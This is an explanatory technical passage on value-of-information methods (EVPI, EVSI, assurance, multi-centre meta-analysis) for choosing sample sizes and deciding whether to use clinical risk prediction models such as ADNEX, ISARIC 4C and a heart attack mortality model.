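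| 500 | 0.00088 | 69% | 710 |
| 1,000 | 0.00103 | 81% | 830 |
| 2,000 | 0.00114 | 89% | 910 |
| 4,000 | 0.00120 | 94% | 960 |
| 8,000 | 0.00124 | 97% | 990 |

The first 100 patients add nearly four true positives a year each. Going from 4,000 patients to 8,000 adds about 30 in total.

Like the EVPI, these figures are sensitive to the prior. With the bootstrap prior, the EVSI of a 1,000-patient study is only about 0.00034, or 270 true positives a year.

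### Other ways to calculate it

The beta-binomial algorithm works only for yes-or-no outcomes and a prior made of independent beta distributions. If the panel has the pilot patients' individual data, it can use a two-stage bootstrap instead. The analyst reweights the pilot sample as before to create a possible population, draws N new patients from it with replacement, and pools them with the pilot sample before choosing a strategy. This is slower but useful for outcomes that develop over time, where some patients drop out before their outcome is known.

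The analyst can also allow for missing data in the planned study by deleting some values from the bootstrap's simulated results. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information accounting for missing data* (2026) develops methods for simulating realistic patterns of missing data in economic models, because existing calculations assume unrealistically complete data.

A prior based on a meta-analysis often has no simple formula, so the analyst has only a long list of draws from it. A more general algorithm handles this case by simulating a study, weighting each draw by how probable the simulated data would be if that draw were the truth, and averaging the net benefits using those weights.

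This method works with any prior, but it can be inaccurate. In the 2025 tests, a million repetitions brought the simulation error of the beta-binomial and bootstrap algorithms below 1%. The error of the general algorithm was over 30% with 100 draws from the prior and over 10% with 1,000, probably because the results of a large study are compatible with only a few of the draws, so the average depends on those few. The researchers' R package, evsiexval, includes a fast version of this algorithm, which makes it practical to use more draws.

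Health economists often use regression instead. As *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* explains, the analyst simulates one study for each draw from the prior, then fits a curve that predicts net benefit from the studies' summary results. The fitted value estimates the net benefit a panel would expect after seeing a study's results, so the analyst does not have to update the prior separately for every simulated study. Sadatsafavi and colleagues think the same approach could speed up calculations for risk prediction models.

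### Choosing a size by precision

Researchers usually choose the size of a validation study so that it will measure the model's performance precisely enough. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method. Researchers assume values for the outcome's prevalence, the c-statistic, the calibration and the spread of predicted risks, then set a target width for the 95% confidence interval of each performance measure. Each target requires a minimum number of patients, and the study needs at least the largest of these numbers.

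The simplest formula is the one for the observed-to-expected ratio. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √((1 − p)/(Np)), where p is the prevalence and N is the number of patients. For ISARIC 4C, the model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with COVID-19, p is about 0.43. If the true ratio is 1, an interval 0.22 wide requires a standard error of 0.056, and therefore about 425 patients.

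The calibration slope usually requires more patients than the observed-to-expected ratio or the c-statistic. Its precision depends on how widely the predicted risks vary, because patients with similar predictions provide little evidence about whether the predictions are spread too widely or too narrowly. In one version of the ISARIC calculation, Riley and colleagues found that estimating the slope with an interval 0.3 wide required 949 patients, compared with 423 for the observed-to-expected ratio and 347 for the c-statistic. Narrowing the slope's interval to 0.2 required 2,137 patients.

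Riley and colleagues argue against relying on the common rule that a validation study needs at least 100 or 200 patients with the outcome. They simulated repeated validations of a perfectly calibrated model and plotted a calibration curve of observed against predicted risk for each. The table gives the spread of those curves over most of the range of predicted risk.

| Patients in each validation | Patients with the outcome | Spread of observed risk at a given prediction |
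|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 20 to 25 percentage points |
| 466 | 200 | 15 to 20 |
| 949 | 408 | 5 to 15 |
| 2,137 | 918 | 5 to 10 |

A study of 233 patients could make a well-calibrated model look badly wrong. The researchers considered 949 a sensible target and thought the small improvement from increasing it to 2,137 would be hard to justify. The calculation assumes complete data, so they advise recruiting 999 if 5% of patients are likely to have missing values. Their program, pmvalsampsize, runs in R and in Stata, a commercial statistics package.

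### Allowing for uncertainty about the targets

This method treats the assumed performance as known. It also doesn't guarantee the target width in any particular study, because the width depends on which patients are sampled. A plan that meets the target on average can miss it about half the time.

In their paper on sample size, Sadatsafavi and colleagues replace the assumed values with draws from a prior. For each draw, they simulate a validation study and record the width of its confidence intervals. The panel can then choose a size for which the average width meets the target, or one with a high probability, such as 90%, of meeting it. Statisticians call this probability "assurance". *Bayesian sample size determination for diagnostic accuracy studies* describes assurance, which is familiar from clinical trials, as an alternative to power. Power is the chance that a trial succeeds if the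 treatment has one assumed effect, and assurance averages that chance over all the effects the prior allows.

They applied these rules to the imaginary validation of ISARIC 4C in London, using the prior from the other UK regions. The target widths were 0.10 for the c-statistic, 0.22 for the observed-to-expected ratio and 0.30 for the calibration slope.

| Rule | c-statistic | Observed-to-expected ratio | Calibration slope |
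|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed assumptions (Riley and colleagues' method) | 359 | 425 | 1,056 |
| Average width meets the target | 351 | 430 | 1,064 |
| 90% assurance of meeting the target | 399 | 522 | 1,181 |

Averaging over the prior hardly changes the required sample sizes, but requiring 90% assurance raises them by 11% to 23%. The increase is largest for the observed-to-expected ratio, partly because the prevalence of deterioration in London is uncertain. If it were only 37%, the lower end of the prior's range, the formula would require about 540 patients instead of 425.

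Sadatsafavi and colleagues provide these calculations in an R package called bayespmtools. The user enters distributions for the prevalence, the c-statistic, the calibration slope and one other measure of calibration. A full calculation takes less than five minutes on an ordinary computer. One function finds the smallest sample that meets a set of targets. Another calculates the expected precision and the EVSI for a fixed sample size, which is useful when a hospital already holds the patient records it would use.

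### Choosing a size by the decision

A narrow confidence interval is useful to the panel only if it helps them choose the right strategy. Sadatsafavi and colleagues therefore propose two further rules based on net benefit. One uses "optimality assurance", the probability that the strategy with the highest net benefit in the study is also the best in the target population. At a 20% threshold, London would need 306 patients for 90% optimality assurance, about a quarter of the number needed for 90% assurance on the slope.

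Optimality assurance is easy to explain to a committee, but like the probability that the model is best, it leaves out how much patients lose from a wrong choice. EVSI includes that loss.

The other rule uses the relative EVSI, which is EVSI divided by EVPI. A relative EVSI of 80% means that the study should remove 80% of the expected loss due to uncertainty. This percentage doesn't show whether the loss is large enough to be worth removing. For example, if a panel already had data on all 23,034 US heart attack patients, a study that recovered 80% of the remaining EVPI at a 1% threshold would be worth only about 3 true positives a year nationwide. Any target percentage is also arbitrary. Avoiding one requires comparing the total gain with the cost of recruitment, which is known as the expected net benefit of sampling.

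### Why 522 patients might be enough for London

London's panel would need 1,181 patients to meet every target. Sadatsafavi and colleagues recommend 522, which meets all the targets except the one for the calibration slope. Going from 522 to 1,181 patients would increase the expected gain in net benefit by only 8.8%. In their simulations of a study of 522 patients, the estimated calibration curve was mostly within 10 percentage points of the true one, except at very high and very low predicted risks.

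The prior is another reason to choose the smaller study. Under the prior, London's calibration slope is between 0.95 and 1.04, an interval less than 0.1 wide. A study of 1,181 patients would aim for an interval of 0.3, so on its own it would measure the slope much less precisely than the panel can already predict it. The same is true of the c-statistic. London's observed-to-expected ratio is less certain, with a plausible range of at least 0.87 to 1.16, and the recommended study would narrow that range. This reasoning assumes that London is similar to the other regions. A panel that doubted this would have more reason to measure the slope.

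The recommendation depends partly on where the EVSI curve becomes flat, which Sadatsafavi and colleagues accept is subjective. The optimality rule alone would have allowed an even smaller study. The value-of-information results also depend on the prior for mean calibration, which may be too wide if the published figures were on the log-odds scale. A narrower prior would probably reduce the value of the study.

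### When precise calibration is worth paying for

A study of 522 patients would be less suitable if doctors planned to tell patients their predicted risks. Net benefit at a 20% threshold depends only on which patients have predicted risks above 20%. If a model predicts 60% for patients whose true risk is 75%, they receive the treatment either way, and net benefit is unchanged. But a patient who is told 60% would be misinformed when deciding about an operation or planning for the months ahead. Riley and colleagues, who emphasise that doctors use predictions for counselling and shared decisions, would ideally have precise calibration across the whole range of risks, and at a minimum around any threshold that doctors might use.

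An error of nearly 10 percentage points also matters more at some predicted risks than at others. It might make little difference to a patient with a predicted risk of 70%. But if the predicted risk is 20%, the true risk could be near 10% or 30%, and some patients would choose differently at 10% than at 30%.

A precise estimate of the calibration slope is also valuable if the panel intends to correct the model using the study's data. The estimated slope then becomes part of the new formula, and any error in it affects every later prediction. With 522 patients, the expected interval for the slope would be about 0.43 wide, so a model with a true slope of 1 could easily have an estimated slope of 0.85. Correcting the predictions on that evidence alone could make a good model worse.

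### Combining the study with earlier evidence

The EVSI formula at the start of this section assumes that the panel will combine the new data with its prior. The sample sizes for London instead follow the usual practice of judging the model on the new data alone. If W is the strategy with the highest net benefit in the study's own data, the formula becomes

EVSI = E[NB(W)] − max{0, E[NB(model)], E[NB(all)]},

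where NB(W) is the true net benefit of that strategy.

Relying on the new data alone spares readers from having to accept anyone's prior, and prevents a company from protecting its model from a bad result by pointing to favourable earlier evidence. It also simplifies the calculation, because the analyst doesn't have to update the prior. But with a small study, ignoring the earlier evidence can leave patients worse off than if there had been no study.

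When the panel combines the new data with the existing evidence, EVSI cannot be negative, because a weak study leaves the decision unchanged. If the panel relies on the new data alone, even a weak study can overturn a well-supported decision. If a US hospital validated the heart attack model on 25 patients, there would be about a one in nine chance that none of them would die. If none did, treating no one would have the highest net benefit in that sample, because any treatment would be unnecessary. A panel that relied on this study alone would stop treating heart attack patients aggressively and lose about 65 true positives per 1,000 patients. If it instead added the 25 patients to the pilot sample, the estimated death rate would still be about 8%, far above the 2% threshold, and the panel would keep using the model.

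The problem is smaller with a study of 100 patients. About 29 of them would be survivors below the threshold, and sparing them treatment is worth 0.6 of a true positive. If the model missed a single death, which has about a 30% chance of happening, the study's results alone would favour treating everyone. Combined with the pilot sample, there would be 3 missed deaths and 176 spared survivors. Sparing those survivors is worth 3.6 true positives, so the model would still be the better choice.

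The table compares the two approaches using the bootstrap prior, under which perfect information is worth about 50 true positives per 100,000 patients. The figures are approximate.

| New patients | EVSI per 100,000 if the panel combines the evidence | EVSI per 100,000 if it relies on the study alone |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | −730 |
| 100 | 8 | −30 |
| 500 | 25 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 34 | 32 |

With 1,000 patients, the choice makes little difference because the new data outweigh the pilot sample. With 100 patients or fewer, a panel that intends to ignore its earlier evidence would do better not to run the study. How large a study must be to be worthwhile depends on the prior. With the flat prior, which makes the model and treating everyone almost equal, a study of 100 patients has a positive value on its own because it has no well-supported decision to overturn.

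Both approaches compare the study with using the best strategy now. Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that some organisations will not adopt a model without a local study, however good the earlier evidence. For them, the right comparison is with the default strategy they would otherwise continue. If that default is treating everyone and the panel combines the evidence, the 1,000-patient study is worth about 230 true positives per 100,000 instead of 34. But 200 of the 230 come from using the model at all, and the organisation could gain them without a study by dropping its requirement for one.

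## When performance differs between hospitals

The calculations so far assume one target population, in which each strategy has a single true net benefit. But a national panel decides for many hospitals, and a model that is clearly worth using on average can still do harm in some of them. More data from the same mix of hospitals will make the estimate of average net benefit more precise, but will not show whether the model does harm at a particular hospital.

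Suppose a panel is considering the invented model from earlier for a whole country. At every hospital, 19% of patients have the outcome, the threshold is 10% and the model's specificity is 60%. Its sensitivity is 90% at four hospitals in five and 60% at the rest, perhaps because staff there measure one of the predictors differently. Compared with treating everyone, the model gains 35 true positives per 1,000 patients where its sensitivity is 90% and loses 22 where it is 60%. If all the hospitals are the same size, the average gain is

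0.8 × 35 − 0.2 × 22 = 23.6 per 1,000.

A panel that knew all these figures could be certain that, at every hospital taken together, using the model is better than treating everyone. But one hospital in five would still do better without the model, and a hospital that has never tested it cannot tell whether it is one of them.

The pooled result shows only which strategy is best if every hospital has to follow the same one. A hospital that has tested the model needs to know which strategy is best for its own patients, given its own results and those of other hospitals. A hospital with no data needs to know the same thing but has only other hospitals' results to use. Wynants, Vergouwe and colleagues (2018), in *Does ignoring clustering in multicenter data influence the performance of prediction models*, recommend choosing the level of validation (single centres or the whole population) to suit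 the question.

### Four values of information

In July 2026, Wynants and colleagues extended EVPI to cover all three situations and added a fourth quantity, the value of learning only how common the outcome is locally. The formulas below for these four quantities have the same form as the earlier EVPI. In them, θ is the true prevalence, sensitivity and specificity at one hospital, and NB(s, θ) is the net benefit of strategy s there. G(s) is the average of NB(s, θ) over all hospitals. Each maximum is over the three strategies, and each E is an average over current evidence.

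EVPIglobal is the value of learning which strategy is best on average, when one decision covers every hospital:

EVPIglobal = E[max G(s)] − max E[G(s)]

EVPIcluster_j is the value to hospital j, which has already supplied data, of learning its own true performance and prevalence ("cluster" is the statisticians' word for a group of patients from one place):

EVPIcluster_j = E[max NB(s, θ_j)] − max E[NB(s, θ_j)]

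EVPIcluster is the same value for a new hospital, which has supplied no data:

EVPIcluster = E[max NB(s, θ_new)] − max E[NB(s, θ_new)]

EVPPIcluster,prevalence is the value to a new hospital of learning only its prevalence, p_new. The extra P stands for "partial":

EVPPIcluster,prevalence = E[max E[NB(s, θ_new) | p_new]] − max E[NB(s, θ_new)]

In the last formula, the hospital knows its prevalence when it chooses but must still average over the sensitivities and specificities the tool might have there.

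In the invented country, EVPIglobal is zero because the panel already knows the averages. EVPIcluster is 0.2 × 22 = 4.4 true positives per 1,000 patients, because a new hospital would use the model and has a one in five chance of losing 22 per 1,000 by doing so. Measuring its own prevalence would not help the hospital, because prevalence is 19% everywhere. If instead sensitivity were 90% everywhere but 55% of patients had the outcome at one hospital in five, the model would lose 25 per 1,000 at those hospitals. EVPIcluster would then be 5 per 1,000, and a hospital could gain all of it by counting its own cases.

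For a hospital that already has data, the value depends on its results so far. The table covers the original version, where sensitivity varies, for a hospital that has tested the model on 10 patients who had the outcome.

| Patients flagged, out of 10 | Chance that sensitivity here is 60% | Best strategy on this evidence | EVPI per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No local data | 20% | Use the model | 4.4 |
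| 9 | 3% | Use the model | 0.6 |
| 7 | 48% | Use the model | 10.6 |
| 6 | 85% | Treat everyone | 5.3 |

A small local sample can therefore raise the value of further study. The hospital where the model flagged 7 of 10 would gain more than twice as much from learning the model's true local performance as a hospital that has never tested it.

EVPIcluster can never be smaller than EVPIglobal, because the term after the minus sign is the same in both but perfect local knowledge lets each hospital make its own choice. Testing the model in hundreds more hospitals would reduce EVPIglobal to zero but leave EVPIcluster at 4.4. Zhang, Do and Lee (2026), in *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models*, show a similar floor on prediction error when a formula predicts a continuous outcome, such as length of stay, in a new hospital. In one of their simulations, the average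 squared error in new hospitals was 5.21. Differences between hospitals contributed 4 and differences between patients 1, so a perfectly estimated formula would have removed only 0.21.

### How a small hospital borrows evidence

To calculate these values, an analyst needs a prior for each hospital and for a new one. *Random-effects meta-analysis of the clinical utility of tests and prediction models* (2018) provides a method, which works as follows:

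1. Each hospital reports how many patients had the outcome, how many of those the model flagged, and how many of the rest it left unflagged.
2. The analyst assumes that each hospital has its own true prevalence, sensitivity and specificity, and that on the log-odds scale these come from a three-dimensional normal distribution. Its averages, spreads and correlations are unknown.
3. A Bayesian program estimates the shared distribution and every hospital's own values together. It also draws values for a hypothetical new hospital.
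4. The analyst calculates the EVPI from these draws in the usual way.

The analyst can also restrict the predictions to a known local prevalence. The 2018 paper applied the method to ear thermometers for detecting fever in children and to a model for diagnosing ovarian cancer. In both cases, clinical utility varied enough between settings to limit how far anyone could rely on it.

A hospital in the meta-analysis ends up with an estimate between its own result and the average. For sensitivity, its own result gets a weight of roughly

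τ² / (τ² + v),

where τ² is the variance between hospitals on the log-odds scale and v is the sampling variance of the local estimate, 1/flagged + 1/missed. Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues (2025), in *Head-to-head comparison of the RMI and ADNEX models to estimate the risk*, estimated these quantities for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, at the 10% threshold. The average sensitivity was 93% with a τ² of 0.65, and the average specificity was 77% with a τ² of 0.38.

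Suppose a small hospital has operated on 70 women, 20 of whom had cancer, and ADNEX flagged 16 of the 20. Then v is 1/16 + 1/4, or 0.31, and the local result gets a weight of 0.68. The estimated sensitivity rises from 80% to about 86%, and its 95% range narrows from 57–92% to 71–94%. With ten times as many cancers and the same proportion flagged, the weight would be 0.95 and the estimate would be 81%.

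Borrowing evidence from other hospitals can change the decision. Suppose ADNEX also spared 35 of the 50 women with benign tumours a referral to a cancer specialist. At a 10% threshold, avoiding those referrals is worth 35/9 = 3.9 true positives, slightly less than the 4 cancers ADNEX missed, so on local evidence alone the hospital should refer everyone. After borrowing, the expected number of missed cancers falls to about 3, while the avoided referrals are still worth about 4 true positives, so ADNEX is the better choice. The EVPI falls from about 9 true positives per 1,000 women to about 3, if the hospital treats its prevalence as known.

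Borrowing data from other hospitals helps only if their results are informative about this one. If ADNEX's true sensitivity here is 80%, for example because of the local equipment, the other hospitals' results have moved the estimate away from the true value.

### ADNEX in 36 centres

Few prediction models have as many external validations as ADNEX. In *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer*, Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues (2024) found 47 studies of 17,007 tumours in 28 countries. Most were small, with a median of 261 tumours. The reviewers judged 57 of the 63 validations to be at high risk of bias, often because they left out patients with incomplete data, had too few patients or did not assess calibration. Only four studies reported calibration. The missing calibration results matter less for net benefit, which already reflects any miscalibration at the threshold.

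The review combined results for women who had surgery, using the version of ADNEX that includes CA125, a protein measured in the blood. At the 10% threshold, the predictions for a new centre were much less certain than the averages:

| Measure | Average across centres (95% interval) | A new centre (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 92% to 95% | 80% to 98% |
| Specificity | 73% to 81% | 47% to 93% |
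| Net benefit | 0.22 to 0.33 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
| Relative utility | 0.45 to 0.61 | −0.12 to 0.78 |

Net benefit varies so widely mainly because prevalence does. The proportion of tumours that were malignant ranged from 4% to 72% across centres, and a centre with more cancers has more true positives to find. Relative utility corrects for this by dividing the model's gain over the better default strategy by the gain a perfect test would make. The average centre gets about half of a perfect test's gain, but the interval for a new centre extends below zero, so a default strategy could be better there. Barreñada and colleagues estimated a 95% chance that ADNEX would be useful in a new centre, or 89% when they used only the two studies with a low risk of bias.

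With its average sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 77%, ADNEX is better than referring everyone only when fewer than about 59% of tumours are malignant. At the centre where 72% were malignant, it would need a sensitivity of about 97% to be better. Its sensitivity there may have been close to that, because the review found that sensitivity tended to be higher, and specificity lower, where cancer was more common.

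The Risk of Malignancy Index (RMI), a score from 1990 that some national guidelines still recommend, was a less settled case in the 2025 comparison. At its usual cut-off, RMI had only a 15% chance of being useful in a new centre among women who had surgery, compared with 96% for ADNEX. When the researchers included women managed without surgery, the chances were 58% for RMI and 99% for ADNEX. With these women included, the interval for RMI's average relative utility ran from −0.27 to 0.32, so even the global decision was in doubt.

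Wynants and colleagues applied their four quantities to ADNEX using results from 36 centres, and provide an R package, MetaNB, for applying them to other models. EVPIglobal was about zero, so a single decision covering every centre doesn't require more data. When each centre's estimates borrowed information from the other centres, ADNEX was the best strategy at all 36. The EVPIs for individual centres were above zero, but typically lower than those based on each centre's data alone.

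The researchers estimated the possible loss from the 3% chance that a default strategy is better in a new centre, assuming 350,000 tumours a year, 20% of them malignant. If every centre knew its own performance and prevalence exactly, the gain would equal 1,134 avoided false positives a year, after subtracting the additional missed cancers. If centres learned only their prevalence, the gain would equal 158. The last two rows below give these figures as true positives, assuming the 10% threshold used in the earlier reviews.

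| | Performance and prevalence known | Prevalence alone known |
|---|---|---|
| Net avoided false positives a year | 1,134 | 158 |
| Per 1,000 tumours | 3.2 | 0.45 |
| Equivalent true positives a year | 126 | 18 |
| Per 1,000 tumours | 0.36 | 0.05 |

Even with perfect information, a centre that sees 300 tumours a year would avoid only one false positive a year on average. Learning the prevalence of cancer alone provides 14% of the value and is by far the cheapest part to obtain. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how well ADNEX performs locally, which a hospital can't learn by counting cancers.

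The gain would also be uneven across centres. All of it would come from the 3% of new centres where ADNEX is the wrong choice, so the gain there must average about 3.2/0.03, or roughly 110 net false positives per 1,000 tumours. That is more than 30 a year for a centre that sees 300 tumours a year. If the true share of such centres were 11%, as the two low-bias studies in the 2024 review imply, and their average loss were the same, the national figure would be about 4,200 instead of 1,134.

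### Hospitals that are not exchangeable

All these figures depend on the assumption that a new hospital is exchangeable with those in the meta-analysis, as London's panel assumed of the other UK regions. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, Manski (2026) objects to this way of combining evidence. In the standard random-effects model, studies are a random sample from "a population of potential studies", and Manski argues that the model's originators never explained what that population is or why the available studies should be a random sample of it. Hospitals that publish validations chose to do so. In the 2024 review, 35 of the 47 studies took place only in cancer centres and two only in other hospitals, so there is least evidence about the hospitals where many women are first seen.

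Manski also objects to averaging over studies, because the average over patients is what matters to a clinician. In the invented country, the one hospital in five where the model does harm might treat 70% of all patients. The average gain per patient would then be 0.3 × 35 − 0.7 × 22 = −4.9 per 1,000, and the panel should reject the model, even though it had looked certain to be best. An analyst can fix this by weighting each hospital by its number of patients when calculating EVPIglobal. The objection about sampling is harder to answer, because no calculation on the studied hospitals can show how the others differ.

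A partial answer is to assume exchangeability only among similar hospitals. A general hospital considering ADNEX could borrow evidence from other general hospitals, or the analyst could add hospital type to the meta-analysis as a predictor. The 2024 review found lower sensitivity and higher specificity outside cancer centres. However, its analysis of discrimination with CA125 included only nine such centres, so a general hospital would have less evidence to borrow and a wider prior.

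Manski's own proposal does not need the distribution of studies. From each study, the analyst determines a credible range of values for the patients of interest, then keeps only the values that lie in every range. If three studies imply survival probabilities of 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1, the combined range is 0.5 to 0.6. EVPI cannot be calculated without probabilities for the values in this range, but a hospital may still be able to decide.

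For example, a hospital unlike those studied might be willing to assume only that ADNEX's sensitivity is between 80% and 98% and its specificity between 47% and 93%. These are the 2024 review's predicted ranges for a new centre, so a hospital that distrusts the review should use wider ones. At a 10% threshold, even the worst combination of sensitivity and specificity in these ranges beats both default strategies if between about 7% and 20% of the hospital's tumours are malignant, so a hospital that accepts the ranges needs to know only its prevalence of malignancy.

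If 30% of the tumours are malignant, using ADNEX instead of referring everyone could lose as many as 23 true positives per 1,000 women or gain as many as 66, so the ranges do not show which is better. Manski favours judging evidence by maximum regret, the largest loss that a choice could lead to. By that rule the hospital should use ADNEX for now, because its largest possible loss is 23 true positives per 1,000 women, compared with 66 for referring everyone.

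By the same arithmetic, the hospital should study sensitivity first. When 30% of masses are malignant, ADNEX is better than referring everyone if its sensitivity is at least 88%, whatever its specificity within the range. The hospital could therefore begin with women in whom surgery has already confirmed cancer, if their records include the ultrasound measurements that ADNEX needs. If the model flagged 95 of 100 such women, the 95% range for sensitivity would be about 89% to 98%, which would be enough to support using it.

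## Choosing between a better model and a larger validation study

A panel with money for more evidence could spend it on improving the model instead of testing it, either by refitting the formula with more patients or by adjusting it to local outcomes. Validation EVPI, the quantity used so far, leaves out that option because it is calculated for a fixed formula.

In an invented example, a hospital's patients fall into four equal groups, A to D, and doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%. The model swaps the risks of groups B and C.

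| Group (250 patients each) | True risk | Predicted risk | Net benefit of treating the group, in true positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 2% | −22.2 |
| B | 6% | 14% | −11.1 |
| C | 14% | 6% | 11.1 |
| D | 30% | 30% | 55.6 |

Doctors who follow the model treat groups B and D, for a net benefit of 44 per 1,000 patients. Treating everyone gives 33. A panel that knew both figures would use the model, and further validation would be worth nothing to it. But a formula with the correct risks would select groups C and D, for a net benefit of 67. The panel is right to choose the model over treating everyone, but it still loses 22 true positives per 1,000 patients because the model is wrong about half of the patients.

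### What the model's errors cost

Development EVPI measures this second kind of loss. In their 2022 paper, Sadatsafavi and colleagues defined it as

EVPI (development) = E[NB(correct)] − max{0, E[NB(model)], E[NB(all)]},

where NB(correct) is the net benefit of treating exactly those patients whose correct risk is above the threshold. The correct risk is the share of patients with the outcome among everyone who has the same values of the model's predictors. In validation EVPI, the first term is instead the average of the best of the three existing strategies. No rule based on the same predictors can do better than the correct risks, so for the same population and evidence, development EVPI is never smaller than validation EVPI.

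Nobody knows the correct risks, so the analyst uses a bootstrap to generate plausible versions of them:

1. Fit the model to the development sample and record each patient's predicted risk.
2. Reweight the patients at random, repeat the whole model-building procedure, and treat the new model's predictions as the correct risks.
3. Using those risks, calculate the net benefit of the original model, of treating everyone, and of treating only patients whose correct risk is above the threshold.
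4. Repeat many times and average each result.

The researchers applied this to 1,000 patients randomly sampled from GUSTO-I, of whom 6.7% died within 30 days. At a 2% threshold, treating everyone had an expected net benefit of 0.0478. The model raised this by 0.0006, about half of the 0.0011 gain expected from the correct model with the same predictors. With 250 patients, the typical model had no expected advantage over the default strategies at this threshold. With all 40,830 patients, the development EVPI was below 0.00001.

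These results suggest different priorities for two heart attack models. The model in the 500-patient validation example was developed on 17,796 patients, so a larger development sample would probably improve it little, but the small validation study left real doubt about whether to use it. For a model developed on 1,000 patients, improving the formula could nearly double its benefit.

Development EVPI applies to the population that supplied the development data, and a new hospital's patients may differ. It also assumes that the model has roughly the right form. Sadatsafavi and colleagues advise caution with machine learning models, where that assumption is harder to check.

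The value of a larger validation study also excludes what a new predictor would add. Suppose a blood test could divide group C into halves with risks of 4% and 24%. Doctors could then spare the low-risk half treatment, a gain equivalent to about 8 true positives per 1,000 patients. More data on the old predictors could not provide this gain. Manski traces the study of this kind of value back to 1980 and shows that, before subtracting the cost of the test, observing another characteristic can never lower the expected benefit of the best treatment rule. *A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research* (2026) also calculates the value of predicting individual outcomes better separately from the value of learning a decision model's parameters.

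### What more development data would add

A developer cannot know the correct risks perfectly, so they need to know how much a sample of a given size would help. *Expected value of sample information calculations for risk prediction model development* (Safari, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2024) extends EVSI to this question. The algorithm generates a possible set of correct risks as before, simulates new patients whose outcomes follow those risks, adds them to the existing sample and refits the model. The EVSI is the average improvement in net benefit over the best strategy on current evidence.

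They again started with 1,000 GUSTO-I patients, this time with a 1% threshold, and scaled the results to 800,000 heart attacks a year.

| Additional development patients | EVSI per decision | True positives gained a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.000049 | 39 |
| 16,000 | 0.00010 | 82 |
| Unlimited (the EVPI) | 0.00011 | 89 |

The conventional method for development studies, which sets targets for statistical precision and overfitting, required 2,013 patients. The target for the observed-to-expected ratio determined this number, as the targets for the calibration slope and c-statistic required only 610 and 106. Safari and colleagues point out that 2,013 is on the steep part of the EVSI curve, which flattens only after about 4,000, so stopping at 2,013 would give up a substantial part of the possible gain.

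The comparison is slightly uneven because the conventional figure is the total needed for a new model, while the EVSI curve counts patients added to the first 1,000. A total of 2,013 therefore means adding about 1,000 patients, which would secure less than half of the possible gain and so strengthens the paper's point. But the whole gain is small. Going from 1,000 extra patients to 16,000 would result in 43 more true positives a year across the United States.

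*A general sample size framework* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2025) describes how to plan development studies for any type of model, including random forests and neural networks. Researchers specify a reference model, simulate thousands of development samples from it, and measure how far the resulting models fall short of the reference model. One suggested target is a 90% chance that the new model keeps at least 90% of the reference model's net benefit.

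That target can be far too easy to meet when the threshold is low. In the 2022 heart attack example, the model achieved 99% of the correct model's net benefit (0.0484 out of 0.0489), but treating everyone would have achieved 98%. A stricter target would be based only on the gain over the better default strategy, and the model achieved about 55% of that gain.

Missing data raise the required sample size further. Martin, Bladon and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations*, simulated the development of models with ten predictors, for which the conventional minimum was 897 patients. With complete data, a model built on 897 patients had only a 53% chance of a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1. When 40% to 60% of patients lacked at least one predictor value, the chance fell below 40%. In some cases, researchers needed twice the minimum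 sample size to match the results from complete data. The development EVPI in these simulations includes the losses from both the limited sample and the missing values, and the loss from missing values shrank as the sample grew.

Martin and colleagues suggest correcting roughly for missing data by dividing the conventional sample size by the proportion of patients with complete data. But in their example, a model for deaths in intensive care, missing data were not the main problem, because even with complete data the conventional minimum of 2,836 patients gave a less than 45% chance of an acceptable slope. With 4,254 patients, the chance was between 56% and 73%, depending on how the researchers handled the missing values.

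### Separating the two sources of uncertainty

A validation study normally reports a confidence interval that reflects only the size of the validation sample. In November 2026, Sadatsafavi and colleagues proposed adding the uncertainty that comes from the development sample and reporting how much each contributes. Let Q be the estimate of a performance measure, such as the c-statistic, let β be the model's coefficients and let d be the validation sample. Then

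Var(Q) = Var_β(E_d[Q | β]) + E_β(Var_d[Q | β]).

The first term, the model's part, measures how much the measure would vary if the developers had drawn different samples of the same size and obtained different coefficients. The second term, the validation part, is the ordinary sampling variance averaged over those possible models. Dividing the model's part by the total gives its share, called M².

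The calculation is simple if the developers have published the uncertainty in their coefficients:

1. Draw a set of coefficients from the distribution that the development data support.
2. Use them to predict the risk of every patient in the validation sample.
3. Calculate the performance measure and its usual sampling variance.
4. Repeat thousands of times. The variance of the measures from step 3 is the model's part, and the average of the sampling variances is the validation part.

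If a model has no simple list of coefficients, the analyst can use versions of it refitted to bootstrap samples. Either way, developers have to supply more than the final formula, and many don't supply this extra information.

One example uses a model built on one non-US region of GUSTO-I (1,231 patients, 99 deaths) and validated on a US region (1,717 patients, 95 deaths). The table gives some of the results, with incremental net benefit in true positives per 1,000 patients. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counting a death as 1 and survival as 0.

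| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval from validation sample only | 95% interval from both sources | Model's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.046 | 0.038 to 0.054 | 0.037 to 0.055 | 12% |
| c-statistic | 0.78 | 0.73 to 0.83 | 0.72 to 0.84 | 36% |
| Calibration slope | 1.13 | 0.91 to 1.34 | 0.67 to 1.58 | 78% |
| Incremental net benefit, 2% threshold | 1.0 | −0.6 to 2.7 | −1.3 to 3.3 | 58% |
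| Incremental net benefit, 5% threshold | 16.6 | 11.6 to 21.6 | 10.1 to 23.1 | 39% |
| Incremental net benefit, 10% threshold | 15.2 | 6.4 to 24.0 | 5.3 to 25.1 | 26% |

The interval for the calibration slope more than doubles in width, while the one for the Brier score barely changes. Whether to enlarge the development sample or the validation sample therefore depends on how the model will be used. If doctors will tell patients their predicted risks, calibration matters most, and the results favour a larger development sample. If doctors will only use the model to select patients at a 10% threshold, most of the uncertainty comes from the validation sample.

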